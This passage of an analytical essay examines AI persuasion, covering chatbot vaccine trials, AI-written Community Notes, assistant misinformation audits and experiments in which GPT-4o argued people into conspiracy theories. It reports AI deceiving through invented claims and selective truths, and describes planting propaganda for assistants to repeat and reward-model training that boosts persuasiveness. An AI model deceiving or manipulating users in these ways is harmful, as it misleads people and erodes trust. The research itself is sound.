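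The chatbot made parents far more likely to consult a health professional (49% did, against 18% in the other group), but it had no clear effect on their willingness to vaccinate. It may have worked by giving parents who were already willing to vaccinate information about prices, ages and appointments. Hou and colleagues didn't give the other group a leaflet with the same information, so it's unclear whether a leaflet would have worked as well.

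In Argentina, a chatbot contacted people about their next COVID-19 vaccine dose. *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* reports that the chatbot more than tripled the vaccination rate compared with sending no message, an increase of 1.56 percentage points. It also raised vaccination more than a one-way reminder did. The rate was still low, but text messages cost little, and a health ministry can send them to everyone on its list.

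### AI fact-checks on X

Community Notes on X give fact-checkers a different way to reach people who didn't ask for help. Volunteers write these short corrections, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note below the original post only if enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025.

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 93 AI-written notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. By May, eight AI accounts were writing half of all the notes X displayed, according to Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. In September, six accounts wrote 55% of them.

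In the best independent test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, MIT researchers Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes roughly 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher. The AI did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful.

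X still displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%) than of the human ones (18%). Its rules let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings, which can leave even a better note with fewer readers.

Community Notes displayed on X seem to slow the spread of false posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reposts fell 46% after a note appeared, though that measures sharing rather than belief. X could display far more notes if it had more raters, because about 88% of notes never get enough ratings for a decision.

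X's engineers disclosed in that paper that the six dominant accounts belong to X itself. They say their software has only the access that any outside AI writer gets, and human volunteers still decide which notes appear. But DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, argues that X has a large cost advantage because it can use Grok and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay. Few volunteers could afford to draft as many notes as X's accounts did in June, when about 240,000 drafts produced 3,600 notes that raters found helpful, a success rate of 1.5%.

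Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, built an AI writer for the midterms. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she describes the work as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post". The bot also had trouble finding facts because state and local election websites often block automated visitors. It had to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what an official had already published.

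AI can produce more corrections, but they still need support across party lines to appear. After the Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press and the state governor disputed this, and both people and AI wrote notes, but none won enough cross-party support to appear.

AI writers also depend on professional journalists and fact-checkers, whom they might seem to replace. The R Street Institute found that AI writers often cited Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking sites such as Snopes. Meta has replaced its professional fact-checking program in the United States with its own Community Notes. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. If companies stop paying fact-checkers, AI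 writers will have fewer reliable articles to cite.

### What slows health agencies down

An agency's doctors and lawyers can approve a leaflet once, but a chatbot writes something new for every user. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, the standard chatbot wrote about 820 words per parent. At that rate, it would write about 8 million words for ten thousand parents, more than any agency could check in advance. A wrong answer could harm a patient and leave the agency responsible.

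The usual safeguard is to restrict what the chatbot can say. *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (Steenstra, Patkar et al., 2026) describes ClaraEdu, an app about HPV vaccination for parents and children. Users choose their replies from a menu, and clinicians checked the content, including the parts a language model had drafted. These restrictions make the app safer but less able to answer unexpected objections.

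Organizations can start using a chatbot quickly. *Leveraging conversational technology to answer common COVID-19 questions* reports that when IBM offered a free trial of its chatbot software during the pandemic, all the organizations studied had it working within about three weeks. But the trial was free, which avoided the slowest part of many public purchases, and the pandemic made the work urgent. An agency buying a permanent service has less reason to hurry.

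Health chatbots also ask for information that people may not want to share. In the United States, federal privacy law requires clinics to protect patients' records, so staff can't simply paste them into a public chatbot. Users also worry about the risks. In *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention*, Lan, Zhu and Cheng (2026) found that people who saw more risk in using WHO's Florence chatbot tended to think WHO was less committed to dialogue with the public. People who rated that commitment highly were more willing to get vaccinated. These are only correlations, and distrust of WHO could equally make people wary of its chatbot.

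Some health workers are uneasy about persuading people at all. The chatbot ClaraEdu asks permission before it discusses the vaccine. If parents object, it invites them to explain their concerns and give their own reasons for vaccinating, because unwanted information might drive them away. Propagandists don't have to follow such rules, though a polite chatbot may also be more persuasive than a pushy one.

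ClaraEdu's trial ended early for political reasons. The researchers planned to recruit 875 pairs of parents and children and to check after 16 months whether the children had been vaccinated. Five months in, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended the grant. The agency wrote that its policy was "not to prioritize" research into why people hesitate to be vaccinated or how to increase their interest. Only 21 pairs had finished the surveys, too few to show whether the app worked.

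The NIH hasn't completely abandoned the subject. Its National Cancer Institute gave a team at the University of Maryland $2.8 million for an AI chatbot about HPV vaccination. But researchers who depend on one government for money can lose years of work when its policy changes, a risk Mike Adams of Natural News doesn't face because he doesn't need grants.

Election officials have lost help as well. In 2020 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran a website called Rumor Control, which quickly answered viral claims about voting. DiResta found it highly useful and believes Donald Trump fired the agency's head, Chris Krebs, because of it. Her bot could have drawn on such a site in 2026.

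### Assistants with a billion users

The best evidence for the mainstream-first assumption comes from general-purpose assistants, made by companies that weren't trying to promote vaccines. More than a billion people use these assistants, which usually give the standard scientific answer to questions about vaccines or the climate. If only one user in a thousand asked about vaccines in a given week, that would be a million people, about fifteen times as many as had tried DebunkBot when Costello gave his estimate.

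No fringe group has anything close to this audience. The companies are also mainstream in the sense that they are rich, and they used their own money to build the models. But most of these conversations don't count as adoption, because the users are looking up information. A parent who is already sure that the HPV vaccine is dangerous may never ask whether it's safe.

How much this helps science depends on whether the answers are right. A fact-checker reviewed 128 of DebunkBot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. That is a very good result, but many of the conspiracy theories the model argued against were old and well documented.

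Assistants do much worse with fresh rumors. NewsGuard regularly tests the leading ones on false claims spreading in the news. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of answers repeating the false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. It was above 28% in January 2026, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

Part of the rise came from making the assistants more useful. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explained that they had often declined to discuss recent news, but by 2025 they answered more questions and could search the web. Declining to answer keeps an assistant from repeating a rumor, but also from correcting it.

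The assistants differed widely. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers and Gemini in about 17%, according to The Decoder. Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier but now repeated false claims in almost half of its answers. These rankings could easily change, because each audit covers only about ten claims. NewsGuard asks each assistant about each claim in three ways, so the gap between Claude and Gemini was two answers out of 30.

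The language of the question also affects how often assistants fail. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten assistants in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. They counted refusals to answer as failures, so not every failure was a false answer.

NewsGuard tests assistants on claims that people are actively spreading, and some of its prompts imitate a user who wants to produce disinformation. These figures therefore don't measure how often assistants get ordinary science questions wrong, so an assistant could fail a third of the tests and still give excellent advice about measles.

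### Planting propaganda

Propagandists who publish false stories for assistants to repeat are most likely to succeed with new or obscure subjects, because an assistant that searches the web may find few reliable articles and summarize the planted ones instead. For example, NewsGuard tested assistants on a Russian operation's claim that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

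The method should work less well on vaccines and climate change, because anything a propagandist adds competes with decades of research and reporting. It is probably most useful for invented quotations and scandals, which reliable sources haven't covered because they never happened. A small group could try it, since websites are cheap, but few could publish millions of articles, as one Russian operation did in 2025.

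### Redirecting a trusted assistant

A company that owns an assistant can change its answers without planting anything. It can rewrite the model's hidden instructions, as Gab did, and the new answers can reach every user the same day. It can also train the model further or change which websites its search tool prefers. Unlike Gab, the owner of a popular assistant could reach people who don't share the owner's views but trust the assistant because its earlier answers were good.

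X gives its owner, Elon Musk, a lot of influence over fact-checking. The company runs both Grok, which many users ask to check posts, and the accounts that write most Community Notes. DiResta says that Musk often amplifies election conspiracy theories. If he wanted the notes to favor his views, human raters could still reject them, but nobody rates the answers that Grok gives in private.

A government could change what an AI assistant says by passing a law or threatening to cancel the company's contracts. It could also change the official sources that AI relies on. The R Street Institute found that notes disputing factual claims cited US statistical agencies more than 3,500 times, and that AI writers cited them at a higher rate than humans did. ClaraEdu tells families that its content comes from Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommendations. If an agency published false figures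 or bad advice, an AI tool built to be accurate might repeat them even if no one had altered the model.

A crude change to the answers would be easy to notice, because users would post the strange ones online. A subtle change, such as always mentioning a rare side effect first, could go unnoticed for much longer. Each answer might be true on its own, so an audit that counts false claims would miss the change. Researchers would have to ask the same questions every week and compare the emphasis of the answers as well as the facts.

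## Is AI as persuasive for false claims as for true ones?

The best-known experiments on correcting false beliefs with AI led to DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory, and each person rated how likely it was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then gave the model the person's evidence and rating and instructed it to argue them out of the belief. The person and the model exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes. A control group talked with the AI about something else.

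In the original analysis, belief fell by 21% in the first experiment and 19% in the second, compared with 1% and 3% in the control groups. The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no sign that the belief was coming back. The conversations also reduced belief, though by less, among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

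Many psychologists had thought evidence would not change these beliefs, because people hold them to satisfy needs such as a feeling of control. Costello and colleagues suspected that the usual rebuttals were too general. A committed believer often knows dozens of details that a skeptic has never heard of, and a language model can answer each one. Later experiments support the basic result. *Just the facts* reports that the effect persisted through most of the changes when eight versions of the conversation were tested on 1,297 people. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that AI also reduced belief in election fraud among Republicans who thought the 2020 election was stolen, and that belief fell most among the firmest believers.

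But *Science*, which published the 2024 paper, issued an expression of concern about it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the screening rules described in the paper didn't match those in the published analysis. The researchers told Retraction Watch that the findings held up when they reanalyzed the data (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the drop still lasted two months.

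All of these chatbots argued for the accurate side, so the experiments couldn't show whether accuracy was what made them persuasive.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, which could make them easier to argue for, but a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it. Believers and skeptics differ in many other ways, so starting with people who were unsure made the comparison fairer.

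The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale. The last column gives an automated fact-checker's average score for the AI's claims, where 100 is completely accurate.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | Accuracy, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.7 | 12.1 | 70 and 79 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 and 89 |
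| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.8 | 11.2 | 90 and 91 |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at refuting them. One participant went from 49% to 99% sure that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behavior.

OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference. The standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the version without safeguards, so a conspiracy site wouldn't have needed an open-weight model or a jailbreak. Newer models may refuse more often.

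People also preferred the AI that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose more. This may be because it encouraged a belief they already partly held, while the other AI contradicted them.

Large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth, a difference that the averages don't show. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% when it argued in favor. Arguing in favor more often produced small changes, persuading people that the theory might be partly true.

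### What the accuracy instruction did

Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by more than half. In about 15% of the conversations, GPT-4o didn't really argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. In these conversations, it often began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it presented accurate facts. Even when it kept arguing for the theory, its effect was about two-thirds smaller than the standard model's without the instruction.

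The remaining effect came largely from true statements. A chatbot can mention a real government program, leave out what the program was for, and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering". In the most accurate quarter of the conspiracy-promoting conversations, belief still rose by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment.

Afterwards the researchers told everyone in the conspiracy-promoting groups that the AI had misled them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment this reduced belief by 17.7 points, leaving people almost 6 points more skeptical than when they started. The new beliefs were easy to correct, at least when the correction came within minutes and began by telling people that the AI had deceived them. Someone who uses a conspiracy site's chatbot is unlikely to get a quick correction or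 be told that the chatbot deceived them.

### More claims, less accuracy

Most political arguments are about what to do, and neither side is simply true or false. The largest experiments on AI persuasion, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 707 such issues. They tested 19 models on British adults and collected 76,977 responses. A correction in February 2026 clarified that there were fewer participants than responses because some people took part more than once.

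Each person rated how much they agreed with a policy, talked with an AI for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was just told to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction. Personal information about the user added less than half a point, so a party's voter files may help a chatbot less than many people fear.

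The number of checkable claims the AI made was a good predictor of how persuasive it was, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the methods that produced more claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims accurate. When the instructions called for facts and evidence, that share was 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one of the experiments.

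The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model eventually runs out of good evidence.

A careful persuader can lose some persuasive effect by removing false claims. Suppose a chatbot makes 25 claims and 38% of them are wrong. If a health agency cut the wrong ones without replacing them, it would lose nine or ten claims and, at 0.3 points each, almost 3 points of persuasion. This is a rough estimate, since the 0.3 is an average association and may not hold for any particular claim. An agency writing about measles could also replace a bad claim with a good one, because so much research exists, but a campaign defending a new local tax might not be able to.

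### How much does a better model help?

The same experiments suggest that raw power matters less than Williams thought when he argued that the establishment would benefit from having more powerful AI. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model increased its persuasive effect by about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different post-training, the further training that shapes how an existing model behaves.

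The researchers also did their own post-training by building a reward model, a second AI that predicts how much each possible reply will change the user's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took an estimated fifty times as much computing power to train. Many models of Llama-3.1-8B's size can run on a laptop. The same method added only 0.6 points to the leading commercial models, so it mostly helped weaker models catch up.

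However, the small model relied on a reward model built from GPT-4o, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's service using 56,283 conversations. At the $20 an hour that Barnes imagined paying, that many nine-minute conversations would cost about $170,000. A conspiracy media company could probably afford this, but a handful of volunteers couldn't. Either group would also have to keep OpenAI from blocking the project or build the reward model from another model. A cheaper method, training the small model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, made it more accurate but not noticeably more persuasive.

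Records of which conversations worked could therefore be more useful than a bigger model, as Kokotajlo expected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in this research, seems to agree. It doesn't allow researchers to share most transcripts from a later study, partly because someone could use them to train a persuasive model.

### Presidential candidates

In December 2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reported similar experiments on elections. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. The researchers told the AI to be respectful and rely on facts. They later ran versions of the experiment during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

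After talking with the pro-Harris AI, people were 2.1 points more likely to say they would vote for Harris. The pro-Trump AI increased support for Trump by 1.4 points. These shifts are small, but two to three times the effect of a typical political ad. The AI also made each candidate's existing supporters a little more likely to say they would vote.

The effects were larger abroad. In Canada, the AI raised support for Mark Carney by 5 points and for Pierre Poilievre by 7.2. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, Poilievre's gain fell to 2.5 points, though Carney's didn't clearly change. In Poland, people who talked with an AI supporting Rafał Trzaskowski were 9.5 points more likely to choose him than people whose AI supported his opponent, Karol Nawrocki. That figure compares two groups that the AI pushed in opposite directions, which makes it look larger than a before-and-after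 change.

Instructions to be truthful didn't make the two sides equally accurate. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that AI can "exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". Two campaigns could tell the same model to be truthful, and one would still spread more errors. David Rand, who worked on both the conspiracy and the election experiments, said in a release carried by The Good Men Project that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". For example, a campaign can list every tax an opponent raised and leave out the ones she cut.

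### AI against human experts

People have always been able to mislead each other with selected facts, but AI can do it with more facts. In the 2026 comparison of AI with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose which policies to argue for. The debaters had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and a chance to win £1,000. Another group, of 19 professional canvassers, had typically held around 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

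Ordinary online workers moved people's opinions by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9 and debaters by 8.3. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any stage. They improved by about a point, which could have been chance, and remained 4.1 points behind.

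The coached debaters caught up with the AI only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally wrote almost 300 words in under a second, whereas debaters had averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under those limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and people said they learned less from it. The coached debaters made only four or five claims, so each of their claims seems to have been more persuasive. The number of claims explains much of the AI's advantage over people, but not everything that makes a person persuasive.

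Accuracy mattered little for persuasion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing errors. Whether they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong.

The researchers didn't let the debaters paste in text, to keep AI out of their replies. Real campaigners can paste prepared answers or let a chatbot write for them. The comparison was also limited to text between strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might be much more persuasive.

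The AI also beat canvassers at raising money. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for Save the Children, asked people to donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity. They raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. People gave away real money, but donating part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller decision than vaccinating a child.

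### How long the effects last

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | How much of the effect remained |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing against conspiracy theories, 2024 | 2 months | No detectable loss |
| Arguing for conspiracy theories, 2026 | No later follow-up | Unknown |
| Political issues, 2025 | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| US presidential candidates, 2024 | Several weeks | About a third |
| Political issues, AI against experts, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 14% for AI; nothing detectable for humans |
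| Donations, 2026 | About 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |

The figure for presidential candidates comes from PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

The effects of debunking lasted best. This might mean that true beliefs are more stable once people have them, but the difference in subjects could also explain it. Voters hear new arguments about taxes and candidates every week, whereas someone who has given up a theory about the moon landing may not think about it again for months. A fair test would compare people an AI had talked into a conspiracy theory with people it had talked out of one. Nobody has made that comparison, because the researchers corrected the false beliefs immediately.

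After five to ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation long before an election would therefore achieve very little. Repeated conversations might achieve more, but these experiments didn't test that.

### The audience was paid

The most important limit on all of these results is that the researchers paid the participants. In the comparison with experts, participants earned about £12 an hour, and half of their conversations about policy lasted 14 minutes or more. A real persuader has to get and hold someone's attention, and usually has to gain some trust.

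Defend Our Courts texted 1.1 million Wisconsin voters, and about 10,000 replied. If its chatbot had moved everyone who replied by the 2.1 points that the pro-Harris AI achieved, it would have gained about 210 votes. The true number was probably lower, since people who answer a text from a liberal group are often liberals already.

Trust affects persuasion even when people are paid to take part. In the 2024 debunking experiments, the AI had less effect on people who distrusted AI or institutions, though it still had some. A health agency has to reach these people, and judging by the HPV vaccine trials, its chatbot may be no more persuasive than a good leaflet even if they open it.

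People may also choose to spend more time with chatbots that promote false claims. The experiments couldn't measure this because the researchers decided which AI each participant talked with. Participants found the conspiracy-promoting AI more informative and less adversarial, and many people would presumably rather return to a chatbot like that than to one that corrects them. If so, two chatbots that are equally persuasive in an experiment could have very different effects over a year.

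### How far does truth help the persuader?

In a single conversation, true claims are only slightly more persuasive than false ones. People can't reliably spot false claims when a chatbot makes them quickly and confidently, and true claims can also mislead them. The truth may have more of an advantage in changing people's minds completely, and perhaps permanently, but the evidence for this is still limited.

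However, instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments barely affected its ability to refute conspiracy theories, while it reduced its ability to promote them by more than half. A health agency can therefore require its chatbot to be accurate without making it much less persuasive, at least on subjects where the evidence is plentiful. An AI company could impose the same requirement on everyone who uses its models, but Mike Adams, whose chatbots run on people's own computers, wouldn't have to follow it.

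## Does adopting first shift the balance between manipulation and defense?

A group that adopts a persuasion tool first may gain a temporary advantage. Whether this shifts the balance between manipulation and defense depends on how the group uses that advantage and how much influence it keeps once its rivals have the tool too.

### How a lead lasts or disappears

A loyal audience is probably the most durable advantage an early adopter can gain. People who subscribe to a channel will see its next message too, so the adopter doesn't have to find them again. Records of which conversations worked can also remain an advantage, as long as rivals can't get them. Control of an institution can preserve a lead for years, but an opponent who takes over the institution can gain that lead, as the Nazis did with German radio.

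Rivals can shorten an early adopter's lead because they can usually rent the same model and copy any public tactic that worked. The effects of persuasion also fade. Distrust is harder to predict because it can hurt groups that did nothing to cause it. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that campaign chatbots may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. A voter who has experienced this may ignore the next chatbot, even one from an honest health agency. Early adopters would then have reached the public before this distrust spread.

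An invented model helps to compare these forces. Let S be a group's influence, in any unit. Each month the group keeps a share k of the influence it had and gains a new amount a:

S(next) = kS + a

Suppose two groups both gain 1 unit a month, but one starts a year or two before the other.

| Share kept each month (k) | Gap when the rival starts, after a 12-month lead | Gap six months later | Gap when the rival starts, after a 24-month lead |
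|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.98 | 10.8 | 9.5 | 19.2 |

When k is 0.7, a second year of lead adds almost nothing, because by the end of it the group has lost nearly everything it gained in the first. Once both groups are active, the gap between them takes about two months to halve when k is 0.7 and almost three years when k is 0.98.

Retention matters more than the date of adoption, so a late starter can also win by keeping more of its influence. If the early group has a k of 0.7 and its rival starts a year later with a k of 0.98, the rival overtakes it in the fourth month.

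The experiments on political opinions suggest a low k. An effect that shrinks to 14% of its original size in five to ten months has a monthly k between about 0.68 and 0.82. Membership can last much longer. A committed movement or a popular newsletter might well have a k of 0.98, which means losing about a fifth of its members in a year.

The main exception is a deadline. If an election takes place while the gap is 3.3, the early group may win several years in office, even though its lead would have almost vanished six months later. The model also has no limit on how many people a group can persuade, and it doesn't include either side taking supporters from the other.

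### What happens when both sides invest more

The model treats the two groups as rivals doing the same thing, but manipulation and defense are different activities, and extra money may help one more than the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied this problem for invasions and cyberattacks and found that as both sides invest more, the attacker benefits first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

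Their cyberattack model is easier to follow. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If each side finds two, the defender has missed eight, and the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds eight, the number falls back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, it is zero.

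Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point stops almost any attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it gets through anywhere, and fails if it is stopped everywhere.

If each possible false claim is a point to defend, propagandists can find gaps. The first two conditions are much more doubtful. *Don't Panic Yet*, by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, cites research in which fact-checks reliably reduced false beliefs but had a negligible effect on how people felt about a candidate or planned to vote. A smear could therefore damage a candidate even if every voter read and believed the correction.

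Covering every point is harder still, because people can always invent another rumor, while a program has a limited number of flaws until someone adds more code. In this respect propaganda is more like a missile attack, where Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the defender ever catches up. More spending by both sides helps the attacker there. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. If ten missiles are fired, two get through on average, and if 100 are fired, 20 do.

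But rumors compete with each other for readers' time, whereas each missile that gets through does as much damage as the first. An attacker who produces ten times as many false stories won't get ten times as much attention, so the missile model probably exaggerates the danger.

The military analogy has other problems. People, unlike territory, choose much of what they read. One propagandist's gain isn't always another's loss, since both can strengthen the loyalty of their own followers. It is also unclear who is attacking. A government that answers a false rumor with a misleading statistic is both attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also covers only a single round of conflict. They expected that more rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern but hadn't explored this in depth. Later rounds matter a great deal in persuasion, because effects fade and a source that lies can lose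 its audience's trust.

One of their results is that defenders benefit when they and attackers tend to find the same flaws. A health agency could use this by asking a language model what rumors people might invent about a new vaccine, then preparing answers before anyone spreads those rumors. This would work better for vaccines, where the same few fears keep returning, than for an invented scandal about one politician.

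Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argued that new technology makes little difference to the balance, partly because deaths from war show no long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objected that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Counting false posts has a similar problem, because the number of posts could double while fewer people believed them.

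### Which defenses work once an attack has begun

| Defense | Who has to adopt it | Does it work after an attack has begun? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake accounts | Platforms, AI companies and investigators | Yes, but usually only then |
| Proof of identity | Platforms and their users | Yes, if existing accounts have to comply |
| Provenance labels | Toolmakers, publishers and platforms | Only once most genuine material has them |
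| Correction | Fact-checkers, platforms and volunteer raters | Yes, for people who haven't yet seen the claim |
| Trusted assistants | AI companies and the public | Better if people already trust them |

A health agency can write corrections, but it needs help to put the other defenses in place. It could be years ahead of its opponents in using persuasive chatbots and still depend on social media companies to remove fake accounts.

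Detection starts late because investigators need activity to examine. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) explains that early bots were often easy to spot because they repeated messages and had simple profiles. Operators now use AI to write large amounts of material, then choose and edit the best of it themselves. They can also change their behavior when a detector starts catching them. Studies of whole campaigns can find groups of accounts that act together, but often only in retrospect.

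One Russian network shows that the old signs of a fake account have become much less useful. In July 2024 American authorities exposed nearly 1,000 fake accounts on X that Russian intelligence had created with an AI tool called Meliorator. According to *AI-driven disinformation*, each account had a realistic AI-made photograph, a plausible name and a backstory that included political views.

Researchers also struggle to test detectors because they don't know how many operations a detector has missed. *TeleTwin* (2026) tries to solve this by simulating 100 Telegram channels, since researchers can know which accounts in a simulation belong to an operation. Its developers compared the simulation with the real channels' messages from June to August 2025. A detector that does well in the simulation may still fail against operators who are trying to avoid it.

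Governments have started to pay for such tools too. The European Union has funded several, including vera.ai and TITAN, according to *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*. As the title suggests, a government that can use these tools to look for foreign propaganda may also interfere with its own citizens' rights.

Proof of identity should work against fake accounts, and Scott Alexander expected platforms to demand it if bots became a nuisance. But this check does little against real people who post what an AI wrote for them, which Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) call "cyborg propaganda" in *Puppets or partners?*. An organizer sends an instruction through an app, an AI writes a different version for each supporter, and the supporters post the messages under their own names. Because the wording varies, detectors that look for repeated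 text miss these posts.

Kunst and colleagues cite reporting on LogiVote, a platform that writes comments for users to post on their own accounts. Its makers market it to mainstream campaigners across the political spectrum, and it has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Strict identity checks would change who benefits from AI, because comments posted this way come from real people. An operation with 50 staff and 5,000 fake personas would lose almost all of its accounts, while a major party with 5,000 willing supporters would keep all of theirs. This might be an improvement, since the supporters are real and have agreed to post, but readers would still think thousands of people had independently reached the same view.

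Provenance labels, which record how a picture or video was made, aren't much use until honest publishers widely adopt them. Suppose 1,000 videos are in circulation and 100 of them are fakes, none labeled. If 20% of the genuine videos have labels, 820 videos are unlabeled and only 12% of those are fake, so a viewer can infer very little from a missing label. If 95% of the genuine videos have labels, 145 videos are unlabeled and 69% of those are fake. Labels can therefore become useful long after fakes start circulating, but one newspaper can't make them useful alone.

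Disclosure by a campaign on its own ad works differently, because it relies on the person who made the fake to admit it. Many AI ads in the 2026 midterms had no disclosure. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes this to a patchwork of state laws. Even if the laws had no gaps, they could be enforced only against people the authorities could find.

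Correction has improved the most. Li and Bakker ran their AI writer on X for three months, and it wrote notes on about 1,600 posts. Almost half of these (783) had no note from a human. Those 783 posts were more often about conspiracy theories and pseudoscience than the posts that only humans had annotated (about 5%, compared with 1.1%), and more often videos (nearly half, compared with about a quarter). Volunteers may skip videos because watching and checking them takes time.

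The AI still covered only a small part of the site. Over the same three months, humans wrote notes on 119,526 posts that it hadn't annotated. A correction also always comes after the claim, so although it can slow the spread of a false post, people who saw the post in its first hour may never see the note.

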